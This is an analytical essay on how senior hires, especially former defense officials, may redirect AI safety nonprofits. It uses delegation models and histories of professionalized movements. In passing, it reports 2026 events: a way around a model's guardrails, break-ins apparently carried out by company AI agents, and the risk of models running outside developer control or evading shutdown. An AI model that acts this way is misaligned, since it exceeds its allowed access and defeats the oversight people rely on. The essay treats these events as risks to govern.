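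Chip export controls divide people along the same lines. Having fewer developers at the frontier would make a later agreement easier to negotiate. But the controls do not restrain American companies, whose agents carried out the break-ins of summer 2026, and they may also deepen the mistrust that makes an agreement difficult. Which effect is larger is a matter of judgment.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves, telling Anthropic that it needed a license to provide two of its models to any foreign person. Anthropic shut the models down for everyone for 18 days. The order reportedly followed the discovery of a way around the models' guardrails (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). The government had used a law meant for foreign rivals as a makeshift way to shut down a domestic company's models,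 and Rasser wants Congress to replace such improvisation with a review agency that has proportionate emergency powers. A House bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). However, withdrawing a model from customers, as Anthropic did, would not stop one already running outside its developer's control.

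Faster military adoption is the tool most likely to make matters worse. It gives AI systems access to weapons and command networks, where failures do more damage, and racing a rival leaves less time to test them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI is already entering nuclear systems without the safeguards needed to manage it. An organization whose director pushed for faster military adoption could end up working against its founders' aims, even if all its papers mentioned safety.

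### The November 2026 framework

Policy proposals that use national security language can also address the founders' concern. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), a short proposal, opens with biological weapons and cyberattacks and claims to draw on decades of national security expertise, but it would also have the government rate AI models for loss of control. It names no author, publisher or sponsor. The Washington Sun, a news outlet, hosts the file, but that does not establish who wrote it, so we cannot tell whether former officials or safety specialists contributed either kind of content.

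Its first part is a common hazard scale, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear hazards and on laboratory biosafety levels. The government's standards agency, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards for each. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test it against real incidents and publish it within six months.

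The second part would place federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. They would review safeguards during development, which answers the objection that testing before release comes too late. Brundage (2026) and many co-authors write that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and the examiners would help with that problem too.

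The third part would require contractors that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions to assess risks, submit to independent testing before deployment and disclose known dangers to the government. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks or recklessly ignored warnings could face civil liability. This would make military adoption safer, though probably slower. The plan barely covers present harms, because the examiners would have to stay out of content moderation and business decisions.

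Official thinking about extreme AI risks was narrower in 2024. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, describes four senators' proposal that year for federal oversight of these risks, which named biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) listed autonomy and alignment among threats to national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* includes loss of control, along with cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, among the areas with a clear link to national security. A recruit who describes AI risk in terms of national security no longer has to leave out the founders' concern about loss of control.

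Loss of control could still get too little attention in the details. The November proposal mentions it by name only once, in the list of what the scale would cover, and describes the examiners' work in terms of theft and misuse. The nuclear analogy may add to the difficulty. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that such analogies are steering AI policy off course. A nuclear facility's hazard category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure, but nobody has a comparable unit for a model's tendency to escape control. Agencies with six months to write the scale might produce precise levels for weapons and cyberattacks but only a vague paragraph on loss of control, the danger the founders care about most.

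## How can one hire redirect an organization, and when is the hire still worth it?

A new policy director can redirect an organization despite rarely having the power to rewrite its mission. The board can reverse the director's decisions or replace the director, but it may not know enough to tell when it should, because organizations hire senior people for knowledge the board lacks. Economists have studied how much control an agent gains by knowing more than the principal, and when the principal should accept that loss of control.

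### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent each spend effort trying to find out which of several projects is best. A principal who finds out picks the project she prefers. If only the agent finds out, he recommends his own favorite, perhaps because it would help his career or take less work, and the principal approves it because choosing blindly would be riskier. If neither finds out, they do nothing.

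Suppose the board of the safety nonprofit learns enough to judge 20% of policy questions for itself, and the director, a former defense official, learns enough to judge 80%. The board gets its first choice on 20% of questions. The director's recommendation prevails on another 64% (80% of the remaining 80%), even though the board keeps all its formal authority, and the organization takes no position on the other 16%. If the board and director would have agreed on nine questions out of ten, the director changes the organization's position on only about 6% of questions. If they would have agreed on half, the figure is 32%.

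Boards lose more real authority when they have too much to supervise or too little time to decide. Short timelines make the second problem worse. If a Senate office wants comments on a draft bill by morning, the director will write them and the board will read them later. Having several principals, such as a nonprofit's two founders and four funders, can also weaken control, because each may leave the checking to the others, and an agent can sometimes play them off against each other.

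Closer supervision also has a drawback in the model, because agents who expect the principal to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole find that the best-run organization gives its head more subordinates than the head can comfortably supervise, which makes a promise not to interfere believable. A board that leaves a well-connected director alone may therefore be making a sensible trade of control for effort.

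Directors whose goals differ from the board's also have a reason to keep it uninformed. In the model, a subordinate shares background information only if the benefit of informing their superior outweighs the risk that the superior will use the information to overrule them. When their goals are very different, the subordinate withholds the information, so a board may learn the least from the directors who most need oversight.

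Sometimes the principal lets the agent act first and can reverse the decision only through a step that is itself damaging, as when a legislature can remove a president only by impeachment. A board that would have to dismiss a famous director publicly is in a similar position. It will step in over a large departure from the mission but tolerate smaller ones, however many, if each does less harm than the dismissal would.

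### When is it worth handing over a decision?

Delegating a decision gives it to someone who is better informed but has different priorities. To compare the two effects, suppose the organization must decide how many people to assign to a bill on loss of control, and the right number by the founders' standards depends on facts about Congress. The board's guesses are right on average but typically miss by three people. The former official's estimates typically miss by two, but the official cares less about loss of control and so assigns *b* fewer people than they estimate are needed, where *b* is the priority gap.

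Suppose also that the harm from a mistake grows with its square, so that missing by four people is four times as bad as missing by two. If the board decides, its average loss is the variance of its error, P, which is 3² = 9. If the official decides, each miss combines a random error *u* with the constant gap, and the average loss is the average of (*u* − *b*)². Multiplied out, that is the average of *u*² − 2*bu* + *b*². The random errors average zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of *u*² is the official's error variance, A, which is 2² = 4. The board should therefore delegate when

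b² + A < P.

With a gap of two people, delegating gives a loss of 4 + 4 = 8, which is less than the loss of 9 when the board decides for itself, so the board should delegate. With a gap of three people, the loss from delegating rises to 9 + 4 = 13, so the board should decide for itself. The break-even gap is the square root of 5, or about 2.2. Because the gap is squared, the loss from differing priorities starts small but soon outweighs the benefit of any expertise as the gap widens.

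The rule depends on several assumptions. It measures losses by the founders' standards, so it cannot be used to judge whether the recruit's priorities are better than theirs. It treats assigning too many people as no worse than assigning too few. It also assumes that mistakes can be reversed. If they cannot, squared error may badly understate the harm.

A constant gap is probably the least realistic assumption for senior recruits. A former defense official may agree with the founders on nearly everything until a proposal would slow American developers. Suppose the gap is zero on nine decisions and six on the tenth. If the board delegates all ten, the average loss is 7.6 per decision, which is still below 9, so the hire looks worthwhile. If the board delegates the nine and keeps the tenth, the average falls to 4.5. But the board has to recognize the tenth decision when it arrives, and the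 director may be the one who describes it to them.

The rule also treats each decision as separate, whereas people who worry about mission drift expect small departures to add up. Suppose the director makes two staffing decisions in a row, and what matters is the total number of people working on loss of control. Random errors partly cancel out, but the gap is in the same direction both times. With a gap of two, the total shortfall averages four people, and the loss is 4² from the gap plus 2 × 4 from the errors, or 24. The board's own two decisions would have cost 2 × 9 = 18. A gap that was acceptable for one decision is too large for two. For *n* decisions that add up in this way, the condition becomes

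n × b² + A < P.

By this measure, even a gap of one person stops being worthwhile at the fifth decision. This result assumes that the board's errors are independent. If the board misunderstands Congress in the same way every time, its mistakes also accumulate, and the case for delegating becomes stronger again.

### Asking for advice, or setting limits

The board could instead ask the former official for advice and keep the decision. If the advice is honest, this is clearly better. The board gets the official's information without the loss caused by the gap, so its total loss falls to 4, whether the gap is two people or three.

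An adviser who wants a different outcome from the person being advised has a reason to slant the advice. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, analyzes a standard version of this problem, with financial advisers in mind. The agent knows the right answer exactly, while the principal knows only that it lies between 0 and 1. For the nonprofit, the question might be what share of the budget should go to work on misuse, and the director always wants 10 percentage points more than the founders would if they knew the facts.

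If the board believed every recommendation, the director would add 10 points to each. The board would learn to subtract them, the director would add more, and precise figures would become uninformative. The director can credibly report only whether the right share is below or above 30%, and the board then picks the middle of that range, 15% or 65%. When the right share is exactly 30%, the director wants 40%, which is equally far from both choices, so the director has no reason to misreport on either side of 30%. If the director wanted a share at least 25 points higher than the board did, even this rough report would not be credible, and the advice would be worthless.

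A cap on the director's discretion works better. The board lets the director choose any share up to a limit, and the best limit in this model is 100% minus the gap. The table compares the three arrangements in Ottaviani's set-up, with the loss from deciding alone set at 100.

| Priority gap | Strategic advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 37 | 12 | 10 |
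| 25 points | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| 40 points | 100 | 192 | 90 |

When the gap is small, the cap hardly matters and full delegation does far better than advice. With a gap of 40 points, full delegation nearly doubles the loss, but a director limited by the cap is still slightly better than no director. But to set the cap correctly, the board has to know the direction and size of the gap, which interviews may not reveal.

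In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) finds, under more general conditions, that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent rather than just ask for advice, as long as their interests don't conflict too much relative to the principal's uncertainty. A founder who knows nothing about Congress should therefore accept a larger difference in priorities with a hire than a founder who has worked there.

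Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. A director who expects vetoes may propose what will pass instead of what the evidence favors, and the board then loses some of the knowledge it hired the director for. Economists disagree about how general Dessein's result is. *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (Marino, 2007) presents a model in which it does not hold, so boards have reason not to treat either answer as settled.

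Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, study a different compromise, in which the principal keeps the decision but commits in advance to a short list of options. Each option leans somewhat toward what the agent wants, so the agent has less reason to distort the advice. This can leave the principal better off than delegating. For example, a board could commit to choosing between two budgets, both of which give slightly more to misuse work than it would like, and then ask the director which one the facts support.

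Some funders are also more credulous than others. In Ottaviani's model, an adviser who cannot tell which listeners will take a recommendation literally exaggerates more as the share of skeptics grows. If half are skeptics, the adviser exaggerates twice as much as if everyone were credulous, and each credulous listener loses four times as much. The skeptics work out the truth and lose nothing. A large funder that sees through a director's proposals may therefore not notice how badly they mislead smaller funders.

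Shared priorities help even if the board never delegates anything. In *Lecture 4*, which covers this kind of communication, Wolitzky (2024) draws the general lesson that advice can be more informative when the adviser's preferences are closer to the decision-maker's.

### When should a principal choose an ally?

Political scientists call the simplest hiring rule the ally principle. *Delegating to Enemies* (Gersen and Vermeule, 2012) defines it as the claim that, all else being equal, principals will rationally give more authority to agents who share their preferences. Gersen and Vermeule add that the principle has failed in many historical cases.

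A former official and a thirty-year-old rarely differ only in their preferences. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, examined how results about delegation depend on the assumptions behind them. According to Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, they found that the ally principle holds when the possible agents are fully informed and differ only in their preferences. It can fail when some agents are more capable than others or when agents lack full information.

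The delegation rule shows why. The former official, with a gap of two people, has an expected loss of 8. A younger candidate who shares the founders' priorities exactly has a gap of zero, so their expected loss is just their error variance. If that is 7, the younger candidate is the better choice, but if it is 8.5, the former official is. Founders who insist on shared priorities regardless of competence are assuming that the younger candidate would learn quickly enough, or that the former official's gap is bigger than it looks.

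Jo adds an exception that depends on who already works in the organization. In Jo's model, staff make a first decision and their boss can change it, but doing so takes time and effort, so the boss lets small disagreements stand. Suppose the founders and staff prefer a policy at 0 on some scale, and the new director prefers 2. If the director overrules staff only when their choice is more than 1 point from the director's preference, the staff can choose 1 and the director will accept it. If the director had preferred 1, the staff could have stayed at 0 and the hire would have changed nothing.

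Loyal staff can thus offset much of a recruit's influence, at least at first. The same reasoning implies, oddly, that an organization that has already drifted needs a director who cares even more about loss of control than the founders do if it is to return to their position. If the staff are at 3 and the new director shares the founders' position at 0, the result will be 1. To get 0, the board needs a director at −1.

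Jo's paper concerns legislatures and government agencies, where the evidence for the ally principle is mixed. Researchers have mostly tested it indirectly, by checking whether legislatures delegate more when one party controls both the legislature and the executive. Jo reviews one study that supports the principle, two with unclear results and one that found no such pattern. A model that works only roughly for Congress should not carry much weight in a dispute over one nonprofit's hire, but it is useful for deciding what to ask about that hire.

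### Influence against direction

The delegation rule treats the organization's reach as fixed, but much of a senior recruit's value is the reach they add. Suppose the former official has an influence of 5 and would spend 30% of their effort on loss of control, while the younger candidate has an influence of 1 and would spend 90%. The former official contributes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to the founders' aim, compared with the younger candidate's 0.9. If the rest of their work neither helps nor harms that aim, the founders should hire the former official, even though the official shows much less interest in their cause.

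The rest of the work may not be harmless. Let each unit of it undo *k* units of progress on loss of control. The former official does 3.5 units of other work and the younger candidate only 0.1, so their net contributions are

1.5 − 3.5k and 0.9 − 0.1k.

The two candidates are equally good hires when 0.6 = 3.4*k*, or *k* ≈ 0.18. Above that, the younger candidate is better. Once *k* exceeds about 0.43, hiring nobody is better than hiring the former official, because the official's other work undoes more than the official's work on loss of control achieves.

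*k* depends on the direction of the shift. For work on testing rules that cover both misuse and loss of control, it is probably negative, so the other work helps. For most work on present harms, it is close to zero. For campaigning for faster military adoption, it could easily exceed 0.18. An interviewer would therefore learn more from asking what the candidate will do with the other 70% of their time than from asking how much they care about loss of control.

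The influence figure should be checked just as carefully, because influence can vary by subject. A former official's contacts may take the official seriously on chip controls but only listen politely on AI systems that evade shutdown. If the official's influence on loss of control is only 3, the two candidates tie at 0.9 before counting any harm. Access on subjects unrelated to loss of control should not count in the official's favor.

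The founders could also have the two candidates work together. If a younger colleague with a firm grasp of the problem persuaded the official to spend 50% rather than 30% of their effort on loss of control, the founders would gain 5 × 0.2 = 1 unit, slightly more than the 0.9 the younger candidate would have contributed as director.

### What the director's audiences reward

Even recruits who share the founders' priorities may shift their work toward whatever other people can see and reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics of this policy feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. When the tasks compete for the same hours, a teacher who moves an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns more and loses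 nothing, so any reward for test scores shifts teachers' time toward the tests.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that, if the unmeasured task is essential, the employer can do best by paying a fixed wage with no bonus. This holds even when the employer could measure the other task well and the employee doesn't mind financial risk. Their model assumes that people enjoy working up to a point, so a fixed wage still gets some effort. The conclusion weakens if doing one task makes the other easier.

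An organization might measure how many briefings its policy director holds but not how much they reduce risk. Suppose a briefing on chip controls takes two hours to arrange, because the director's contacts already want one, and a briefing on loss of control takes eight. In 40 hours, the director can arrange 20 of the first or 5 of the second. If the board judges the director by the number of briefings, it rewards a focus on chip controls regardless of the organization's mission statement. The organization can therefore drift even if the director and founders agree about everything.

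With a fixed salary, the board's pay doesn't pull a senior hire away from the mission, but rewards from other people still can. Aghion and Tirole count career prospects among the private benefits that lead agents to recommend projects their principals would not have chosen. For example, a former official who hopes to return to government after the next election has to stay credible with future colleagues, who may find talk of runaway AI eccentric. Journalists and committee staff also reward familiar topics with calls and invitations.

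Such pressures widen the gap in the delegation rule. If a director's own priorities differ from the founders' by only one person on the staffing decision, the loss from delegating is 1² + 4 = 5, which is below 9, so the board should delegate. If career pressure adds another 1.5 to the gap, the loss rises to 2.5² + 4 = 10.25, and the board should keep the decision. A candidate who answers sincerely in an interview would reveal the difference in priorities but not the effect of career pressure.

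This doesn't clearly count against older candidates. A retired general with a pension and no further ambitions has less to lose by sounding eccentric than a thirty-year-old who wants a job in Congress. Younger candidates who hope to stay in AI safety instead face pressure to tell funders what they want to hear. That may keep the organization's stated mission intact while leaving its leaders badly informed about what policymakers will accept.

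Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two responses that do not involve pay. One is to limit outside activities, which they find matters most when the inside work is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission can safely run errands during the day because the commission gives them a reason to return to selling, but a policy director on a fixed salary who also advises a defense contractor has no similar incentive. The other is to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A nonprofit could hire the former official to run congressional outreach and have someone else decide which policies would reduce the risk, though a person with high standing might not accept the smaller job.

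### How one appointment leads to others

The changes described so far depend on the director's own decisions, and a board can undo them by replacing the director. Changes in the staff last longer, and they can happen even if nobody dislikes the mission. Suppose nine of an organization's ten employees put loss of control first, as the founders did. A new director hires ten more people, mostly from professional networks built in government, and only four of them put loss of control first. The proportion who do has now fallen from 90% to 65%, or 13 of 20 employees. If the organization keeps growing in the same way, the proportion will reach 50% after forty hires in total and keep falling toward 40%.

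Departures can speed up the drift. If four of the original nine leave during the first round of hiring because the organization no longer resembles the one they joined, 9 of the remaining 16 share the priority, or 56%. In Jo's model, departures also remove the protection that loyal staff provided. As employees who share the director's goals replace those who don't, the director no longer has to spend effort overruling anyone.

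But a falling share does not prove that the director caused the decline. The founders might have found only six of the ten more people like themselves that they needed. The share would then have dropped to 75% anyway, and the director would account for 10 of the 25 percentage points. The number of people who put loss of control first also rose, from nine to 13. The mission suffers only if the newcomers change what the organization does, for instance by voting on its priorities or choosing the next hires.

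*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) explains why founders care so much whether an employee shares their mission. In its model, some people value the success of a particular mission for its own sake, and they work harder for an employer who shares it. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the founders, 0.3 to an employee who shares their mission, and 0.1 to one who prefers a related mission. The best bonus is half the difference between the founders' value and the employee's, provided neither employee has a much better offer elsewhere, so the founders offer the first employee 0.15 and the second 0.25. They pay the second employee more even though that employee succeeds only 35% of the time, compared with 45% for the first.

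Those figures concern how hard people work, but the worry about senior recruits is mostly that they will change what the organization works on. An energetic director who pursues the wrong aim could do more harm than a lazy one. Besley and Ghatak address this worry more directly by letting the principal (here, the founders) adjust the mission to motivate the agent (the hire). In a simple case, the best compromise is halfway between what the two want. If 0 means working only on loss of control and 1 means working only on misuse, founders at 0 who hire someone at 0.6 would settle on 0.3.

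Founders who make that bargain knowingly have changed their strategy, which is not mission drift. But the next compromise can start from where this one ended. If the founders retire and their successors regard 0.3 as the mission, another recruit at 0.6 moves the compromise to 0.45, a second step the founders might well have refused.

Besley and Ghatak cite mission drift as a reason for having trustees, and suggest promoting insiders to preserve the mission. They also warn that an organization whose staff all share one view becomes conservative and hard to change. If new evidence showed that the founders had misjudged the main danger, a nonprofit with 90% agreement might be the last to act on it. Someone less attached to the favored answer has more reason to investigate alternatives, so a small difference in views can improve the information a board receives.

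Besley and Ghatak expect that if a donor makes money conditional on a different mission, the staff will lose motivation and the organization will become less productive. This applies even when the donor is trying to correct drift by restoring the original mission, if most of the staff have come to prefer the new one.

### Do shared values matter most where work is hard to monitor?

In the forum debate on experience, the more careful writers agreed that a hire's values matter more in some jobs than in others. The economic models support the usual version of this claim, that values matter most where work is hard to check. If the board can detect and correct half of a director's departures from its priorities, a gap of three people shrinks to 1.5, and the loss from delegation falls from 13 to 1.5² + 4 = 6.25, which is enough to turn a bad hire into a good one. The accountants in that debate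 are the easy case, because an auditor can find most of their mistakes.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar result by considering a principal and agent who have the same objective. The principal then needs no incentive pay and can let the agent decide how to divide their time, even among tasks that nobody can measure. This is a strong argument for hiring a policy director who shares the founders' priorities, since the director's success might consist of a catastrophe that doesn't happen.

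Hiring a director who shares the mission requires founders to be able to tell who does. In Besley and Ghatak's model, each side can see the other's type perfectly, but real employers depend heavily on what applicants tell them. A board that can't judge the director's work may also be unable to judge the director's sincerity.

Poor monitoring hides incompetence as well as disagreement. Suppose the founders choose a younger candidate who shares their priorities completely but understands Congress so badly that the variance of the candidate's errors is 10. The expected loss is then 10, compared with 9 if the board relies on its own guesses and 8 if it hires the former official with a gap of two. The new director's sincerity will be obvious at every staff meeting, but the board may take years to find out that the advice is bad.

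## What happened when other movements hired professionals?

Models of delegation can show that a senior hire might redirect an organization, but not how often this happens. AI safety organizations are too young to settle the question, so the best evidence comes from older movements whose organizations came to be run by paid leaders, such as the American campaigns for abortion rights, civil rights and nuclear disarmament. Many of these organizations changed their tactics, and some became more stable. Clear cases of professionals replacing an organization's goals are much harder to find, and several of the changes that critics blame on professionals had begun before the professionals arrived.

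### The iron law and its critics

In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels proposed an "iron law of oligarchy", which holds that any large organization, however democratic at first, ends up ruled by a small group of leaders. Later writers combined this argument with Max Weber's work on bureaucracy. *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (Kleidman, 1994) summarizes the resulting theory, in which leaders act cautiously because they want to keep the organization alive, avoid provoking powerful opponents, and protect their careers inside and outside the organization. People who worry about hiring the former defense official expect similar caution from someone who hopes to return to government.

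Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash disputed the law in 1966. They argued that an organization's path depends on public sentiment, its relations with the rest of the movement, its successes and failures, and its leaders. Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald (2012) recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* that the class that led to the paper had discussed organizations that split, merge, vanish, become more radical or become more democratic. If they were right, growing caution is only one possibility, and researchers have to find out when it happens. Kleidman cites an early counterexample, a 1977 study in which paid leaders tended to be more radical than volunteer members.

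Much of this research uses "professional" to mean a paid leader, who may have spent a whole career inside the movement and need not have skills or credentials from outside it. A climate organizer, like the one the AI safety nonprofit Humans in Control has appointed, fits this meaning much better than a former official who spent twenty years in government. The studies are therefore better evidence about salaries, formal structure and outside money than about priorities carried over from another profession.

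### Abortion rights

In a 1988 study, the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg compared pro-choice organizations over time. She distinguished the entrepreneurs who start such organizations from the professionals who make careers of maintaining them. Professionals tended to introduce formal membership lists, voting rules and governance structures. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides on this research, she found that these changes made organizations more stable in unfavorable conditions, helped them form coalitions and moved them toward more institutional tactics.

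NARAL's history suggests that professionals were only part of the reason. It began as the National Association for Repeal of Abortion Laws. After the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade* in 1973, it became the National Abortion Rights Action League and grew more professional and formal. Staggenborg wrote in *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict* (2024) that this helped it maintain itself and use lobbying and litigation. But the movement had already lobbied and litigated before 1973, alongside holding demonstrations and running abortion referral services. After the ruling, its opponents turned to Congress, state legislatures and the courts, so defenders of abortion rights had to work there as well.

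NARAL's aim also changed, from repealing laws to defending a right, because the movement had won. NARAL became more stable and changed some of its tactics as professionals took over, but the movement's situation was already changing at the time. The stability may have had a downside, since *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) associates professionalization in the abortion rights movement with less innovation in tactics and strategy. An AI safety organization that stopped looking for new methods would not have drifted from its mission, but it could still fail at it.

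### Civil rights

In the 1970s Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that formal organizations tame poor people's movements, because building an organization uses up energy that would otherwise go into disruptive protest. In 1986 J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert investigated a related suspicion, that wealthy donors had tamed the Black civil rights movement. They combined newspaper data on protests with data on funding to examine whether outside money and professional organizations had started the movement, and whether elite funders had then co-opted or channeled it. Funders co-opt an organization by changing its goals, and channel a movement by giving mostly to its moderates, who then grow relative to everyone else.

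Funding followed the protests and went mostly to moderate organizations, especially after the mid-1960s. It declined after 1973, when disruption had subsided. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that the funding had channeled the movement in a more moderate direction. But some donors supported known militant groups, apparently without meaning to co-opt them, and the money did not seem to distract the movement from its more militant "Black power" agenda. Kleidman reads the same study more pessimistically, concluding that the funding helped to moderate the movement as a whole and demobilize its volunteers. Both readings could be right if the militants kept their agenda but lost influence to better-funded groups.

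Channeling can change a movement even if no organization in it drifts. Suppose a moderate group and a militant group each have a budget of $1 million, and a foundation gives the moderates another $3 million. The moderates' share of the movement's spending rises from 50% to 80%, though neither group has changed its aims. Funders of AI safety could have the same effect by preferring organizations led by well-known former officials. The field would shift toward the subjects those officials work on, and a review of individual hires might find nothing wrong.

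Moderates may also owe some of their funding to radicals. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that donations to moderate Black organizations rose while other groups were becoming more militant, and concluded that the militancy had increased donations. If an AI safety nonprofit's income grows after it hires a respected moderate, the hire may not be the reason.

### Peace campaigns

Kleidman compared the organizations behind three American peace campaigns: one for neutrality in 1936 and 1937, one against atomic testing from 1957 to 1963, and one for a freeze on nuclear weapons from 1979 to 1986. He used documents and interviews, and he had been active in the freeze campaign. He asked how paid staff affected volunteers, but his histories also record what happened to the campaigns' aims.

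The freeze campaign comes closest to what founders of AI safety organizations fear. But a paid staff member, Randy Kehler, came up with its most successful early tactic, putting the freeze on local ballots. His 1980 referendum passed in 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts. Paid staff can evidently innovate, although Kehler was already an activist who had resisted the draft during the Vietnam War.

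Once the nuclear freeze campaign became popular, foundations and donors from outside the peace movement helped raise the national office's budget to $1.3 million a year and its paid staff to 25. The office focused more on Congress and helped local chapters less, and its demands became more moderate. Some critics blame sponsors with ties to the Democratic Party, while others think the staff let politicians take over the campaign's leadership. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in 1983, Ronald Reagan won re-election in 1984, and outside funding then fell sharply.

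The campaign's softer demands were a change in goals, or at least in what it was willing to ask for. But Kehler became its first national coordinator in 1981, so money and access to Congress may be able to moderate an organization even when the movement's own people run it. Kleidman also points out that the new money for a time let the national office do more for local groups. Donors did not start the campaign, which seems to be normal. *Professionals, Homemakers, and Moral Witnesses* (2025) finds that foundation money for the movement against nuclear weapons has typically followed windows of opportunity.

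The campaign of the 1930s is more relevant to the fear that recruits will have other loyalties. All its top staff stayed on the payrolls of the peace groups that had created it. The pacifists among them did not want to build a rival that might attract more people than pacifism did, and the internationalists had mixed feelings about neutrality and did not want a permanent lobby for it. So they kept control at the top, left local groups little room for initiative, and closed the organization before its planned two years were up. This was not mission drift, because these people had founded the campaign, but a board that hires someone who expects to return to a government department or a company still has reason to ask which employer's interests that person will put first.

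### Managers and executives in ordinary charities

Research on charities in general is closer to the question of outside expertise. Hwang and Powell (2009), in *The Rationalization of Charity*, studied a random sample of San Francisco Bay Area charities with data from 2003 and 2004. They measured whether the charities used strategic plans, independent financial audits, quantitative program evaluation and consultants. *Managing Through Challenges* (Gammal, Simard and colleagues, 2005) reports that more than 200 nonprofit leaders took part in the project. Charities with paid staff and full-time managers used these practices more. Leaders with a background in management promoted them, while leaders from traditional professions such as law and medicine differed little from leaders without credentials. Boards should therefore be careful about applying findings on "professionals" to a particular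 lawyer or military general.

All these practices concern how a charity is run, so the study is evidence of changed methods, not changed goals. Because its data cover only one period, it also cannot show whether managers introduced the practices or charities that already favored them hired managers. Outside pressure may explain part of the pattern. Horvath's *Organizational Supererogation and the Transformation of Nonprofit Accountability* followed 200 Bay Area nonprofits from 2002 to 2016, as demands for reporting and evaluation multiplied. The nonprofits exceeded these demands even though they thought them ill-suited to their work. *Managing the Magic* finds that Bay Area nonprofits' management practices often don't match the way they describe themselves. Outside factors, such as whether someone rates the organization, predict the direction of the mismatch better than professional leadership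 does.

The largest recent study concerns board members, not chief executives. Wang and Elfenbein (2026), in *Business Executives on Nonprofit Boards*, used American tax filings from 2010 to 2021 to examine 5,442 nonprofits that appointed a business executive after at least two years without one. They compared each with similar nonprofits that appointed other kinds of directors in the same year. Contributions rose by about 12% relative to the comparison group, and program spending grew. Program revenue rose more when the executive was more senior. The wording of mission statements changed modestly, and the nonprofits introduced slightly more new programs.

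This is some evidence that outsiders can change stated goals. Since the comparison group also gained new directors, the arrival of new people is unlikely to explain the whole difference. But nonprofits already planning to expand or change direction may have sought executives for that purpose, and matching them with similar organizations cannot fully rule this out.

Wang and Elfenbein found no sign that the changes in mission reduced fundraising. That does not mean the original donors approved. In their model, a donor judges the impact of each dollar as

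θ − κΔ,

where θ is how effectively the organization uses money, Δ is the distance between its mission and the donor's ideal, and κ is how much the donor minds that distance. Let κ be 1, and suppose that a new director raises θ from 1.0 to 1.2 but moves the mission from 0 to 0.3. A founding donor whose ideal is 0 now values a dollar's impact at 0.9, down from 1.0. Someone whose ideal is 0.6 also values it at 0.9, up from 0.4. If the second person starts giving more than the first withdraws, donations rise even though the mission has moved away from the founding donor.

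Studies of new chief executives face two more problems. First, nonprofits often change how they describe their missions, whoever leads them. *The Influence of Organizational Characteristics, Environmental Factors and Changes on Nonprofit Missions* (Berlan, 2012) reports a preliminary analysis of 48 internationally active nonprofits, 44 of which substantially changed the description of their purpose in their tax filings over about twelve years. The analysis found 93 changes in 520 yearly observations, or about 18% a year. If each year is independent, about 45% of nonprofits (1 − 0.82³) would change their wording within three years of an appointment even if the new leader had no effect. Second, some of these changes probably made little difference to the nonprofits' work.

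Nonprofits also tend to replace their leaders when something has gone wrong. NC State University describes a study of 998 American nonprofits in the arts, health and human services. Those whose spending had fallen by 20% over three years were 50% more likely than others to seek a new chief executive. A leader who arrives during a crisis may change the organization's course because the old course was failing. To isolate the leader's effect, a researcher would have to compare nonprofits that changed leaders with similar ones in the same trouble that kept theirs.

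### What carries over to AI safety organizations

Many AI safety nonprofits have been professional from the start. They fit a type that John McCarthy and Mayer Zald described in the 1970s, in which paid staff start and run an organization and raise money instead of recruiting volunteers. These nonprofits cannot repeat NARAL's change from a looser organization into a professional one. A leader whose views formed in another profession would be new to them, but the movement studies contain little evidence about that, and their findings about members, money and time are more useful.

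*Replacing Members with Managers?* (Walker, McCarthy and Baumgartner, 2011) examines advocacy groups that have professional staff but no members. Without members, an organization loses a source of resistance. The founders of SANE, the main organization in the campaign against atomic testing, had planned a lobbying office with a small outreach effort. Activists unexpectedly formed 175 local chapters, then demanded and won a major role in national policy. After Congress accused SANE of communist ties, many volunteers considered the top staff's response timid, and many of them left. The board of an organization without members would have to learn of such discontent from its staff or funders. However, SANE's chapters gained influence at the expense of the coalition that had founded it, so members could also cause changes that founders would reject.

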